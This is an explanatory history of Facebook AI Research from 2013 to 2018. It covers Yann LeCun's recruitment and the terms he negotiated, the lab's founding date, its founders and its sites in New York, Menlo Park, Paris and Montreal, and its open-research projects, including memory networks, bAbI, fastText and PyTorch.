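# The founding of Facebook AI Research and its early leaders, 2013–2018

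## How and on what terms Facebook founded the lab in 2013

Facebook, the social-media company renamed Meta in 2021, created the research laboratory Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in December 2013 to work on artificial intelligence. Its first director was Yann LeCun, a French-born computer scientist and professor at New York University (NYU) who had spent most of his career on neural networks. The lab started in New York and in Menlo Park, California, where Facebook has its headquarters. Five years later, it had offices in eight cities, according to TechCrunch's *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018).

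Facebook had never had a research lab. LeCun told TechCrunch that the company had until then worked on engineering projects with deadlines of six months or less, and that his main task at the start was to define what research at Facebook would mean. He could bargain because he already had a professorship that he liked and did not want to leave. The terms he negotiated determined where the lab would be located and how freely its staff could work and publish. Several other people can also claim to have founded FAIR, and sources disagree about the year it was founded.

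### Neural networks and the race to hire

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, multiplied by their weights, and passes on a result. In supervised learning, a programmer gives the network an example with the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's output closer to that answer. After enough examples, the network can sort images that were not used in training. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The first layers come to detect simple features such as edges, and later ones detect shapes and whole objects. With older methods, experts had to choose those features by hand. A convolutional network, the type LeCun developed for images, applies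 the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter for edges works in every part of it.

LeCun took up neural networks when few other researchers were interested in them. Most had abandoned the idea after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky published a book-length critique of the early versions in 1969. LeCun recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) that, as an engineering student in Paris in the early 1980s, he spent days in a library near Versailles looking for the abandoned papers. According to his official biography, Meta's *Yann LeCun*, he received a doctorate in 1987, held a postdoctoral post at the University of Toronto, and joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988. In Toronto he worked with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the few others who still believed in neural networks.

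At Bell Labs, LeCun built a convolutional network that could read handwritten digits. The manufacturer NCR put it into bank machines in the mid-1990s, and Fortune (2025) reported that it at one point processed 10 to 20 percent of all checks in the United States. But on the day LeCun celebrated the launch, AT&T announced that it was splitting into three companies, and his managers soon directed him to other work. He ran AT&T's image-processing research department from 1996, left the company in 2002 and became a professor at NYU in 2003. At NYU he kept making neural networks larger and training them on more data, as did Hinton and, at the University of Montreal, Yoshua Bengio.

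Opinion of neural networks changed in 2012 at the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in which software had to identify objects of 1,000 types in photographs, with five guesses for each. Hinton and two graduate students entered a network of the same kind as LeCun's check reader. Its five guesses included the right answer about 85 percent of the time, more than ten percentage points better than the second-best system. MIT Technology Review reported that LeCun's group had done more than any other to prove the techniques but had not managed to enter. "To some extent this should have come out of my lab," LeCun said.

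Companies began to compete for the few people who knew how to do this. Hinton and the two students had set up a company, DNNresearch, a few months before Hinton put it up for silent auction during the December 2012 meeting of NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main research conference on neural networks. According to a history of the period on a 3M company blog, the bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind, and Google won with 44 million dollars. Hinton went to work part-time for Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus later described an "arms race" for AI talent among six companies, including Facebook, and wrote that their offers of resources and freedom drew researchers away from the leading university departments.

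### The AI team of September 2013

Facebook began with a small group. On 20 September 2013, Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, described a new group of eight people whom colleagues called "the AI team". Srinivas (Srini) Narayanan, an engineering manager, was helping to assemble it. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato came from Google Brain. Yaniv Taigman, who was working on face recognition, had arrived in 2012 when Facebook bought Face.com, the company he had co-founded. Lubomir Bourdev and Keith Adams were also members.

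Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, named the news feed as an obvious place to use deep learning. An average user could have seen about 1,500 updates at the time, and Facebook's existing software cut these to the 30 to 60 it rated most important. Schroepfer wanted better choices because users had more friends and were looking at their phones in spare moments. He also suggested that deep learning could help people organise their photos. Narayanan said the group would work both on applications for Facebook's products and on general research, which the company would make public.

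Facebook was already planning to do some open research before it announced LeCun's appointment. On the company's quarterly earnings call in October, Zuckerberg said that the group's purpose was "to do world-class artificial intelligence research" using the knowledge that people had shared on Facebook.

Accounts of the company's motive differ a little. An article in The Conversation that December treated Facebook's investment as Zuckerberg's answer to Google's purchase of Hinton's firm. Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* begins with Zuckerberg, Schroepfer and other executives asking what would let the company thrive for the next 10 or 20 years, while some of its engineers were already trying out convolutional networks. These accounts can both be true, and the timing, nine months after the auction, makes it likely that Google's purchase played some part.

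### How Facebook recruited LeCun

LeCun gave the most detailed account of his recruitment around the time he took the job, to the NYU Center for Data Science, which he had founded and directed. Facebook first called him and Bengio for advice on how to get into deep learning. It then put LeCun in touch with Schroepfer and asked whether he would like to join.

He said no. He was happy at NYU and saw himself as an academic in the long term. He had projects in computational neuroscience and robotics that he could not do in industry, and he did not want to leave New York. Facebook asked him to suggest other good people, and he named several.

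LeCun next spoke with Zuckerberg by telephone. Zuckerberg wanted to create a research lab, and LeCun repeated that he would not leave NYU or New York. Later, on a trip to California, LeCun visited Facebook and the two talked in person. By then it was clear to LeCun that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced lab with very ambitious goals, and the company accepted both of LeCun's conditions. TechCrunch also reports that LeCun had dinner at Zuckerberg's house shortly before the lab began, possibly on the same trip. At the dinner, he explained how a company should organise a research lab and in particular why it should practise open research, publishing its results and code for anyone to use. Zuckerberg replied that openness was in the company's DNA.

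The agreement, as LeCun described it in various interviews, came to this:

- He would stay in New York.
- He would keep his NYU professorship part-time.
- The lab would have ambitious, long-term goals.
- Its researchers would have some freedom in what they worked on.
- The lab would be open about its research.

LeCun stated the first three terms publicly at the time, but the other two come mainly from later interviews he gave as a Facebook employee. In 2015 he told Popular Science that Zuckerberg had offered him something close to "carte blanche" and expected in return the best AI research lab in the world. He used a slightly softened version of the phrase in The Next Web's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020). LeCun may have tidied up the memory. Narayanan's promise of public research in September 2013 independently supports the part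 about openness, but the freedom is harder to check from outside.

LeCun could build a lab from scratch while keeping his students, postdocs and teaching at NYU. Facebook's New York office, at 770 Broadway, was a few minutes' walk from his NYU office, so he could do academic research at the university and lead projects better suited to industry at Facebook. He gave up the directorship of the Center for Data Science, where Raghu Varadhan became interim director, and expected his university lab to do less applied work. By 2015, he was working at NYU one day a week, according to MIT Technology Review.

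LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that students, faculty and postdocs who had hesitated to consider NYU were now taking an interest in it, though he gave no figures and was speaking to his own institution.

Facebook got a director who had run an industrial research department at AT&T and whose reputation would attract other researchers. Because LeCun refused to move, the company also had a reason to hire in New York, which he considered an advantage in itself. Columbia, Cornell's new technology campus and several data-science institutes were nearby. The city had people with industrial research experience, and some Europeans were willing to move to New York but not to California.

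Facebook management's larger concession was to pay for research with no product attached. Schroepfer wrote in 2018 that he had refused to create a research lab for his first five years at the company, but changed his mind in 2013 when it became clear that AI would be critical to Facebook's long-term future. "It was a big change for the company," he told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*. He also said that he still judged the lab by its effect on Facebook's products, but was more patient with it than with a product team. The freedom LeCun negotiated therefore had a limit, at least for Schroepfer, who had pushed for the lab.

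### The announcement of 9 December 2013

LeCun announced the lab on his Facebook page on Monday 9 December. Drobnis (2013) reproduced the post for American computer scientists in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*. LeCun wrote that Facebook had created a new laboratory with the "ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial ...". He had agreed to direct it and would remain a part-time professor at NYU, where he would do research and teach. He added that the lab was hiring.

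Zuckerberg went to that year's NIPS, a conference of some 2,000 people. The night before the public announcement, he held a small reception for leading researchers and, according to MIT Technology Review, told them that LeCun was starting the lab. The Conversation reported that he spent the rest of his visit recruiting, and that academics were startled to see the head of so large a company doing it himself.

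The lab belonged to Facebook, but AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) presented its founding as a partnership between Facebook and the university. MediaPost's *Facebook Taps NYU's LeCun To Lead AI Lab* (2013) described a partnership with NYU's Center for Data Science for research in data science, machine learning and AI.

Facebook named New York, Menlo Park and London as the lab's locations. It chose New York because of LeCun's terms and Menlo Park because the company had its headquarters there. Details of the London office were unclear even that week, and Facebook later chose Paris for its first European lab.

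### The founding date and the founders

Sources date the founding of FAIR to September 2013, December 2013 or 2014. The September date comes from the formation of the eight-person team. Zuckerberg said in October that the group had formed in September, and a December press report, *Facebook hires NYU deep learning expert to run its new AI lab* (2013), presented LeCun as the new head of a lab that Facebook had launched three months earlier. Facebook's page on Taigman links the team to the lab by crediting him with having "helped start" FAIR.

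LeCun's announcement supports a December 2013 founding date, and the company has kept to that date since. In December 2018 Facebook wrote that it had created the group five years earlier, and Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) dates the launch to "late 2013".

Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* (2025) dates the lab's founding to 2014. That date has some basis. LeCun was to take up his post on 1 January 2014, according to Daily Research News Online's *Facebook and NYU to Open Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2013). When Facebook opened its Paris office in June 2015, it wrote that it had been building FAIR for "a little more than a year" (Facebook, 2015), which fits a start in 2014 better than one in September 2013.

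The lab as an institution is best dated to December 2013, when it had a director, a public mission and named locations. The September team was its forerunner, and LeCun was due to start work in January 2014.

The list of founders is less certain, though every version includes LeCun. The Next Web credits him alone, while an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) credits "a group that included" him. There is good evidence from the time for Rob Fergus, an NYU colleague who worked on computer vision. In the week of the announcement, The Conversation reported that Facebook had appointed LeCun and Fergus together to lead the new labs. Only LeCun had the title of director.

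The claim that Serkan Piantino co-founded FAIR rests on later biographies. Piantino was an engineer who had worked on the news feed and founded Facebook's New York office. Tech:NYC's *Serkan Piantino* calls him a co-founder of the lab, but he has sat on the board of Tech:NYC, a technology-industry group, and the wording may be his own. The Org's *Serkan Piantino* lists him as FAIR's director of engineering from October 2007 to June 2016, but those dates probably cover his whole time at Facebook, since the lab did not exist for the first six of those years. The claim is plausible because an engineering director who already ran the New York office would have been a natural partner for LeCun in setting up a lab there, but there is less evidence for Piantino than for Fergus.

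## The sites and the people who led them

LeCun's refusal to leave New York set the pattern for how the lab grew. Facebook put most of its later sites in cities where the researchers it wanted already lived and taught, so that they could keep their university posts. "Basically you have to get the talent where it is," LeCun told journalists in July 2018 (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook’s Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*). Two months earlier, according to GeekWire, he had written that Facebook chose its cities for their universities and supply of skilled people. His list of cities left out Menlo Park, where the company already had its headquarters.

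### New York

New York was the lab's main office in its first years. When Popular Science visited in 2015, LeCun was working there with about 20 engineers and researchers. Rob Fergus led vision research, Léon Bottou led language research, and both sat in LeCun's corner of the office. Many of the early recruits had worked with LeCun before. He said his boss at Bell Labs had once told him that someone running a department should never compete with their own people and should only hire people smarter than themselves.

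Fergus had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI laboratory. Like LeCun, he kept his NYU post part-time while he ran the vision group. Facebook already used the group's work to tag photos automatically, and Fergus wanted to do the same for video, which is hard to search because much of it has no description. In tests in 2015, the group's software could identify the sport in a clip and tell baseball from softball and rafting from kayaking. Popular Science suggested that Facebook might use such software to catch pornography and copyrighted material, a job it had usually given to outside contractors. Fergus later left the company and returned in 2025 to lead all of FAIR.

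Bottou had known LeCun longer than almost anyone else at the lab. The two began writing neural-network simulators together in 1987, at first for the Amiga home computer. Bottou recounts in *Biography* that he took an engineering degree at the École Polytechnique that year and a doctorate in computer science at the Université de Paris-Sud in 1991. He spent a year at AT&T Bell Labs, chaired a small data-mining company and returned to AT&T in 1995. He then worked at the Princeton laboratory of NEC, an electronics company, from 2002 to 2010 and at Microsoft until February 2015.

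Bottou joined FAIR in March 2015 as a research lead. GeekWire reported at the time that he was one of six new recruits, three of whom came from Microsoft Research. The other two from Microsoft were Anitha Kannan, who had worked on computer vision and online shopping search, and Michael Auli, who worked on machine translation.

Bottou's main subject is how to train programs on very large amounts of data. Much of his work concerns stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a program's weights after each example or small batch instead of after a pass through all the data. Each adjustment is less accurate but takes far less computation, which makes it practical to train on millions of examples. A paper on these trade-offs that he presented in 2007, while at NEC, won a prize for lasting influence at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. Facebook wrote at the time that he had more recently turned to causal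 inference, the study of how to identify causes from data. Bottou left FAIR in February 2026 for the Flatiron Institute, a research centre of the Simons Foundation, having concluded that understanding AI was more important than just building it.

Vladimir Vapnik, who founded statistical learning theory, joined as a consultant in November 2014. The theory is the mathematics of how well a program trained on a limited set of examples will do on new ones. At Bell Labs, he and LeCun had published a technique for measuring a learning program's capacity, which is roughly the range of patterns it can fit. A program with too much capacity for the number of examples can memorise them. By 2015, Vapnik was interested in whether programs could learn from the kind of cues a teacher gives a student, as well as the right answers.

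### Menlo Park

In 2015, the Menlo Park site was about as large as the New York site. Its senior researchers included Larry Zitnick and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had been on the AI team in September 2013.

Zitnick has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University. He came to Facebook from Microsoft Research, where he was a principal researcher in the Interactive Visual Media group, according to Microsoft's *Vision to Language*. He had developed PhotoDNA, which Microsoft, Facebook, Google and police agencies use to find illegal images online.

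It is unclear exactly when Zitnick moved to FAIR, but he was there by 2016, when he spoke as an AI research lead at the LDV Vision Summit, a computer-vision conference. His title was research manager when he gave a lecture called "Reasoning About Our Visual World" at Carnegie Mellon, apparently in November of that year.

Zitnick worked on recognising objects and on the relation between images and language. He led COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large set of labelled photographs for training and testing vision programs. In his 2016 conference talk, *Computers Still Have a Long Way to Go on Visual Reasoning*, he argued that more data would not be enough to produce AI. The best captioning programs could describe a man riding a wave on a surfboard because they had trained on many similar pictures, but they failed on unusual ones. Zitnick wanted researchers to work less on recognition and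 more on reasoning. As a test of progress, he proposed visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about a picture.

It is also unclear who managed Menlo Park before 2018. In July of that year, Facebook wrote that Jitendra Malik had "recently joined" from the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the site. Malik was one of the most influential researchers in computer vision and had helped build up Berkeley's AI group. He stayed at Berkeley part-time to advise students, and FAIR gave money to the university's AI lab. Menlo Park also had some responsibility for researchers elsewhere. In March 2018 a Facebook spokesman said that Luke Zettlemoyer, a language researcher the company had just hired in Seattle, would report to Menlo Park.

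### Paris

On 2 June 2015 Facebook announced a third site, in Paris, its first outside the United States. AFP's *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015) reported that the company had first considered Britain, but gave no reason for the change. Schroepfer said that Facebook chose Paris for its concentration of talent in computing and AI. Facebook also took France's tax credit for research into account, according to Gènéthique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015), which drew on a report by the French broadcaster BFM.

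Another attraction was INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science. Facebook had an agreement with INRIA that let researchers, doctoral students and postdocs take part in joint studies. The Paris team was to work on image recognition, speech recognition and language, and on the computing systems needed for this research.

The Paris team was small at first, with six researchers according to AFP and five according to Gènéthique. Silicon Republic's *Facebook opens AI research lab in Paris, first outside US* (2015) reported a plan to reach 12 within the year, but LeCun told AFP that it would be the biggest AI research facility in France and continental Europe. One early recruit, Camille Couprie, had been a postdoc with LeCun at NYU and came from the French energy research institute IFP Énergies Nouvelles.

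Florent Perronnin was the site's first director and had to build a team from nothing. He trained as an engineer at the École nationale supérieure des télécommunications in Paris and took a doctorate at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Before Facebook hired him, he spent ten years in industrial research at Xerox's European centre and a Panasonic laboratory, according to Passebon's *Ces Français ont un incroyable talent* (2016). His computer vision research won several public competitions, including ImageNet, according to XPRIZE's *Florent Perronnin*.

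Antoine Bordes succeeded him. Bordes received a doctorate in machine learning from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris in 2010 and then was a postdoc in Bengio's lab in Montreal. From 2004 to 2009 he had worked regularly with the NEC laboratory in Princeton, where Bottou was employed, according to VideoLectures' *Antoine Bordes*. He held a research post at CNRS, France's national research organisation, before joining Facebook as a research scientist in 2014. His main interest was using neural networks to understand language, especially to answer questions and hold conversations.

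Bordes had taken over in Paris by January 2018, when he spoke for the site as its director. He may have done so earlier, because Perronnin was representing Naver Labs Europe, the research arm of a South Korean internet company, at a conference in July 2017. Bordes later became a managing director of FAIR. The Org's *Antoine Bordes* lists him at Helsing, a European defence-technology company, from March 2023.

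By January 2018 the Paris site had 30 researchers of 12 nationalities, according to Quartz. LeCun said that some visas were easier to get in France than in the United States, which had become slightly less attractive to some researchers. The site also drew researchers from Africa.

On 22 January 2018 Facebook announced that it would double the number of researchers in Paris to 60, raise the number of doctoral students it supported from 10 to 40, and invest €10 million over five years. Paris would then have about 100 researchers and students, nearly as many people as all of FAIR employed at the time. Facebook also promised ten servers for French public research institutes and closer work with INRIA, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

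The €10 million probably did not include the new researchers' salaries. It came to €2 million a year, and *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive* (Meyer, 2018) reported that it would pay for doctoral scholarships and for servers and data for public institutions. Campus France's *Choose France* put the sum at three times the existing budget. The number of doctoral students at the start is less certain, since Facebook wrote in July that the programme had grown from 15 places to 40.

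The announcement coincided with a summit at Versailles where President Emmanuel Macron was trying to attract foreign investment from the heads of 140 companies. Google also announced an AI research centre for France at the summit, and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, met Macron that day. Meyer thought the investments were largely what they appeared to be, but that they also gave Facebook useful arguments when European lawmakers were challenging it over hate speech, privacy and tax.

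### Montreal

Facebook announced its fourth site, in Montreal, on 15 September 2017. Joelle Pineau, an associate professor of computer science at McGill University, was to lead it. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau attended the launch at McGill's Faculty Club, along with the federal science minister, Quebec's economy minister and the mayor, according to McGill's *Professor Pineau to head Facebook's AI lab* (2017).

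Like LeCun four years earlier, Pineau did not want to leave her city. In *A conversation with Dr. Joëlle Pineau* (2017), she said that her talks with Facebook became much more serious once the company was interested in opening a lab in Montreal. Of the city's two main AI groups, McGill's specialised in reinforcement learning and the University of Montreal's, where Bengio taught, in deep learning. Facebook wanted to be nearby when their students graduated. In the company's announcement, *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal*, LeCun also mentioned the city's start-ups and the government's support for AI research.

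The new site would concentrate on reinforcement learning and dialogue. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which to choose by receiving rewards when they lead to good results. The method suits dialogue because a conversation is a series of decisions, and each reply affects what the other person says next. Pineau said many existing bots could manage only a short exchange. In a longer conversation, a program has to keep track of what people said earlier. Some of her team would work on other subjects, including computer vision and video.

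Pineau studied how machines can make good decisions when their information is incomplete or wrong. Unlike the effects of a chess move, the effects of an action in most real situations are uncertain, and a program that plans several actions in a row must allow for that at every step. Pineau had applied her methods to robotics, health care, games and conversation. She co-directed McGill's Reasoning and Learning Lab and continued to spend half her time in academia while building up the Facebook site. She later directed all of FAIR, from 2023 until she stepped down in 2025, as Fortune reported.

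Facebook hired a second Canadian expert along with Pineau, according to McGill University's *Canadian brain-grab intensifies as Facebook hires two AI experts* (2017), which summarises a Globe and Mail article but does not name the expert. The expert was probably Pascal Vincent of the University of Montreal, whom Facebook listed in July 2018 among the FAIR researchers who also held university posts. LeCun's announcement did not include a target size for the Montreal team.

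Facebook funded local research as well as hiring from it, as it later did in Paris. Four days after the launch, it promised US$2.625 million over five years to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds groups of researchers across many institutions. According to NYU Tandon's *Facebook announces major AI commitment to CIFAR* (2017), the money would pay for a chair in AI at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) and continue Facebook's support for a CIFAR programme, Learning in Machines & Brains. Facebook was therefore partly funding a programme that LeCun, the head of its own lab, directed with Bengio.

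### Headcount and the sites added in 2018

FAIR grew almost fourfold between 2015 and mid-2018, though the published figures do not all cover the same kinds of staff. Popular Science's figure for 2015 combines about 30 scientists and 15 engineers, while most later figures refer to researchers.

Quartz reported that the lab had roughly 100 staff in January 2018, but Statt put the number of researchers at around 130 in the Verge article *Facebook AI chief Yann LeCun is stepping aside*. The higher figure is more likely, because the three older sites already employed 105 researchers in September 2017, before Montreal opened, and the lab had about 170 people by July 2018. VentureBeat reported that those 170 people made up more than half of all Facebook's researchers.

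| Date | People at FAIR | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | About 45, including 15 engineers | Popular Science |
| September 2017 | 105 researchers, not counting Montreal | McGill University |
| January 2018 | Roughly 100 staff | Quartz |
| January 2018 | Around 130 researchers | Statt |
| July 2018 | About 170 | Vanian |

In May 2018 Facebook made its teams in Seattle and Pittsburgh separate labs, with the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Jessica Hodgins leading the one in Pittsburgh. By then it also had a site in Tel Aviv. In July it added the Oxford vision researcher Andrea Vedaldi and the team of the start-up Bloomsbury AI in London, more than four years after it first named London as a location for Facebook AI Research.

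## How open research worked and what it produced

LeCun had made open research a condition of joining Facebook, and he kept arguing for it for years. Much of his argument concerned hiring. He told The Next Web in 2020 that scientists earn their reputation by influencing other scientists, so the best of them will not join a company that forbids them to talk about their work. Openness mattered especially to FAIR's part-time professors, whose doctoral students needed publications to get jobs. Apple, long secretive about its research, reached a similar conclusion and told researchers at NIPS in December 2016 that its AI staff would start to publish. Jitendra Malik said in Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) that Facebook's researchers chose their own subjects and could publish results that reflected poorly on the company.

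LeCun also thought AI was too hard for any one company, and he told Popular Science in 2015 that it would take the whole research community. Facebook did not yet have the science for the products it wanted to build, and being slightly ahead of Google would not provide it. He thought no company was ever more than a few months ahead, so Facebook gained more by helping the whole field move faster.

His third reason was that outsiders would improve what the lab released. FAIR's researchers were already working with people at Twitter and Google's DeepMind on Torch, a software library for building neural networks.

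Rivals could copy Facebook's published work, but LeCun argued that even with the same code they would find it much harder to put a new method into services with so many users. He told Popular Science that a working idea could reach 1.5 billion people within a month. Facebook made its money from advertising, so it had less to lose by giving away AI software than a company that sold it.

### From paper to product

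FAIR's researchers usually posted their papers on arXiv, a free online archive where scientists share work before formal review, and submitted them to conferences. They often also released the code. Outsiders could then test and extend the work, and Facebook could use it in its products.

The text program fastText, which FAIR built in 2016, went through all these steps. It sorts text into categories and represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. In a 2017 paper, the researchers also gave vectors to fragments of three or four letters, so the program could handle unfamiliar words by using their parts. Facebook wrote in 2018 that fastText had cut some training jobs from several days to a few seconds, and that other publications had cited the original paper more than a thousand times. Outsiders used fastText to suggest replies to messages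 and, in one case, to choose internet comments for a theatre script. Facebook used it to classify text in 19 languages.

### Memory networks

In October 2014, Weston, Chopra and Bordes published *Memory Networks*, one of the lab's first influential papers. They tried to solve a problem with recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time. Such a network compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size list of numbers, so it tends to lose facts from early in a story. The researchers gave their program a separate memory that it could search.

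The basic version saves each sentence in the next empty slot. When a question arrives, the program compares it with every stored sentence and gives each pair a score:

$$s(x,y)=\Phi_x(x)^\top U^\top U\,\Phi_y(y)$$

Here x is the question and y is a stored sentence. The function Φ turns each into a long list of numbers that records which words it contains but not their order. U is a table of weights that shortens each list (to 100 numbers in the story experiments). The program multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts U so that a question scores highly with the sentences that help to answer it.

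Weston and colleagues tried this on a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* in eleven short sentences. Near the end, Frodo travels to Mount Doom, drops the ring there and goes back to the Shire. To answer "Where is the ring?", the program has to do the following:

1. It scores every sentence against the question and picks the one in which Frodo drops the ring.
2. It searches again, using the question and that sentence together, and finds the one in which Frodo travels to Mount Doom.
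3. It scores every word it knows against the question and both sentences, and gives the highest-scoring word, "Mount-Doom", as its answer.

Characters drop or leave the ring several times in the story, so the program also has to track which sentence came last. The researchers added features that record the order of the sentences. For names such as Frodo, which were not in the training data, they had the program represent an unknown word by the words around it.

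They trained and tested the program on stories from a simulation in which four characters moved between five rooms and picked up or dropped three objects. There were 3,000 questions for training and 3,000 for testing. In the hardest version, the program answered questions about both people and objects, and the evidence could be up to 65 sentences back. The table compares it with an ordinary recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to remember information for longer.

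| Method | Questions about people, easy version | Questions about people and objects, hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 60.9% | 17.8% |
| LSTM | 64.8% | 29.0% |
| Memory network, one search | 31.0% | 18.5% |
| Memory network, one search, with sentence order | 60.2% | 44.4% |
| Memory network, two searches, with sentence order | 100% | 99.9% |

In the hardest version, most of the improvement came from the second search. The comparison somewhat favored the memory network, because its training data marked which sentences supported each answer, and the recurrent networks could not easily use that information.

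The researchers also tested a memory network on 14 million simple facts taken from the web. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds, was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for an earlier program by Bordes and others. When they joined this network to the one trained on stories, the combined program answered that the milk was in the office, where Fred had carried it, and that milk comes from cows, but its answer to what milk tastes like was "milk taste like milk".

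Press reports emphasized the Tolkien example. The names were new to the program, but the sentences followed the same patterns as its training stories. The test therefore showed that the program could apply those patterns to unfamiliar words, which is much simpler than reading the novel.

DeepMind was working on a similar idea, the Neural Turing Machine. LeCun recalled that DeepMind posted its paper three days after Facebook's to avoid being completely scooped. The arXiv dates, 15 and 20 October, are five days apart, which still supports his point about how close the labs were.

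Facebook next published a test that anyone could use. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question that each test one skill. In one task, a program reads that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, then must answer what Gertrude fears. Others involve counting objects, working out who "they" refers to, or finding a route between rooms. A program had 1,000 training questions for each task and passed if it got 95 percent of the test questions right, a threshold the researchers called arbitrary.

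The LSTM passed none of the tasks. The original memory network passed seven. An improved version passed 16 but failed at counting, listing objects, judging positions and finding routes. With ten times as much training data, it passed the counting task but still failed at positions and routes, which the researchers thought would need a general search procedure.

They released the questions and the program that generated them, and other researchers soon built on both. Later in 2015, a FAIR team that included Weston and Fergus developed a version that didn't need the supporting sentences to be marked. It gives every sentence a weight and blends the sentences according to those weights, as *Working Memory Networks* (2018) explains, so it can learn from the answers alone. This is a form of attention, which is central to today's language models, though those models descend more directly from work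 on translation in Bengio's lab. DeepMind researchers tested their own design on the bAbI questions in *MEMO* (2020), by Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) still used the questions a decade after their release.

Some researchers doubted that this line of work would lead to conversation. In August 2015 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told MIT Technology Review that language needed logic and planning, which were very different from sorting images and sounds. Gary Marcus, an NYU psychologist who studied how humans learn language, doubted that networks could learn it from annotated examples, because context can reverse the meaning of a sentence. He thought there might never be enough data for language.

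Language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, have since resolved both doubts. They now hold long conversations, reason through problems in several steps and write working software. Marcus had a point about annotation, since the models learned mostly from unlabelled text. LeCun said in 2015 that "the revolution is on the way", but he is not satisfied with the result. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he granted that current systems can manipulate language but said that they "fool us into thinking they are smart".

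### PyTorch

Torch dated from 2002, and FAIR released its own additions to it in 2015. By then, having to write programs in Lua was a drawback, because few researchers used the language for anything else. A small group at FAIR, led by the engineer Soumith Chintala, kept Torch's fast numerical code and built a new library, PyTorch, around it in Python, which most machine-learning researchers already knew. Facebook announced PyTorch at the beginning of 2017.

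Besides its use of Python, PyTorch attracted researchers because it ran each line of code immediately, like an ordinary program. With TensorFlow, Google's widely used library, researchers at that time had to describe a whole computation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch recorded the operations as it ran them, then worked backwards through the record to calculate how each weight should change. Researchers could stop a program halfway to inspect it, or let the network take a different shape for each example, which was useful for sentences of different lengths.

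By late 2018, according to Facebook, PyTorch was the second-fastest-growing project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla spoke at its first developers' conference that October. Facebook also combined PyTorch with Caffe2, the library it used to run neural networks on more than a billion phones, to turn experiments into products faster.

Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch in September 2022, when it moved the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Meta shares the new foundation's governing board with companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, while a separate group of maintainers makes the technical decisions. PyTorch is the best evidence for LeCun's claim about outside use, because competitors now pay engineers to improve a tool that Meta relies on.

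### Generated images and reproducible results

Several of the lab's leaders also worked on less famous projects, including two on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and others in Bengio's lab introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks that train against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to tell them from real photographs.

In 2015, Fergus and three colleagues published a GAN that starts with a small, blurry image and adds detail in stages. In a test, people mistook about 40 percent of the small images it generated for real photographs, compared with about 10 percent for a standard GAN.

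GANs were hard to train, partly because a judging network that became too good gave the generating network little information about how to improve. In 2017 Bottou, Chintala and Martin Arjovsky, a doctoral student at NYU, proposed the Wasserstein GAN, in which the judging network instead estimates how far the generated images as a group are from the real ones. This made training much more stable.

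Pineau studied whether other researchers could reproduce published results. In 2017 she and colleagues, mostly at McGill, ran one reinforcement-learning program ten times, changing only the random numbers it started from. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the results looked as if they came from two different methods. She later helped introduce a checklist at NeurIPS that asked authors to report the details others would need to repeat their work.

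### What Facebook kept private

A published method is hard to check if nobody else has the data. Facebook wrote that it released code and data "where possible", but it kept its users' data and the systems that ran its services private.

In 2014, Taigman, Ranzato and two colleagues published a paper on DeepFace, a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person. It was right 97.35 percent of the time on a public test set, almost as often as people, who scored 97.53 percent. The researchers had trained it on 4.4 million labelled Facebook photographs of 4,030 people, more than 300 times as many pictures as the public set contained. Facebook did not release these photographs, and could hardly have done so without exposing its users. Outsiders could therefore read how DeepFace worked and compare their own programs with it, but they could not repeat the training.

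LeCun told Popular Science that he was confident Facebook's face recognition was the best in the world, and that it set the company apart from academic labs. By 2015 Facebook was using DeepFace to tag photos automatically. Facebook's data advantage over academic labs later grew. In 2018 it published results from networks it had trained on 3.5 billion public images with hashtags, about ten times as many as in any earlier published work.

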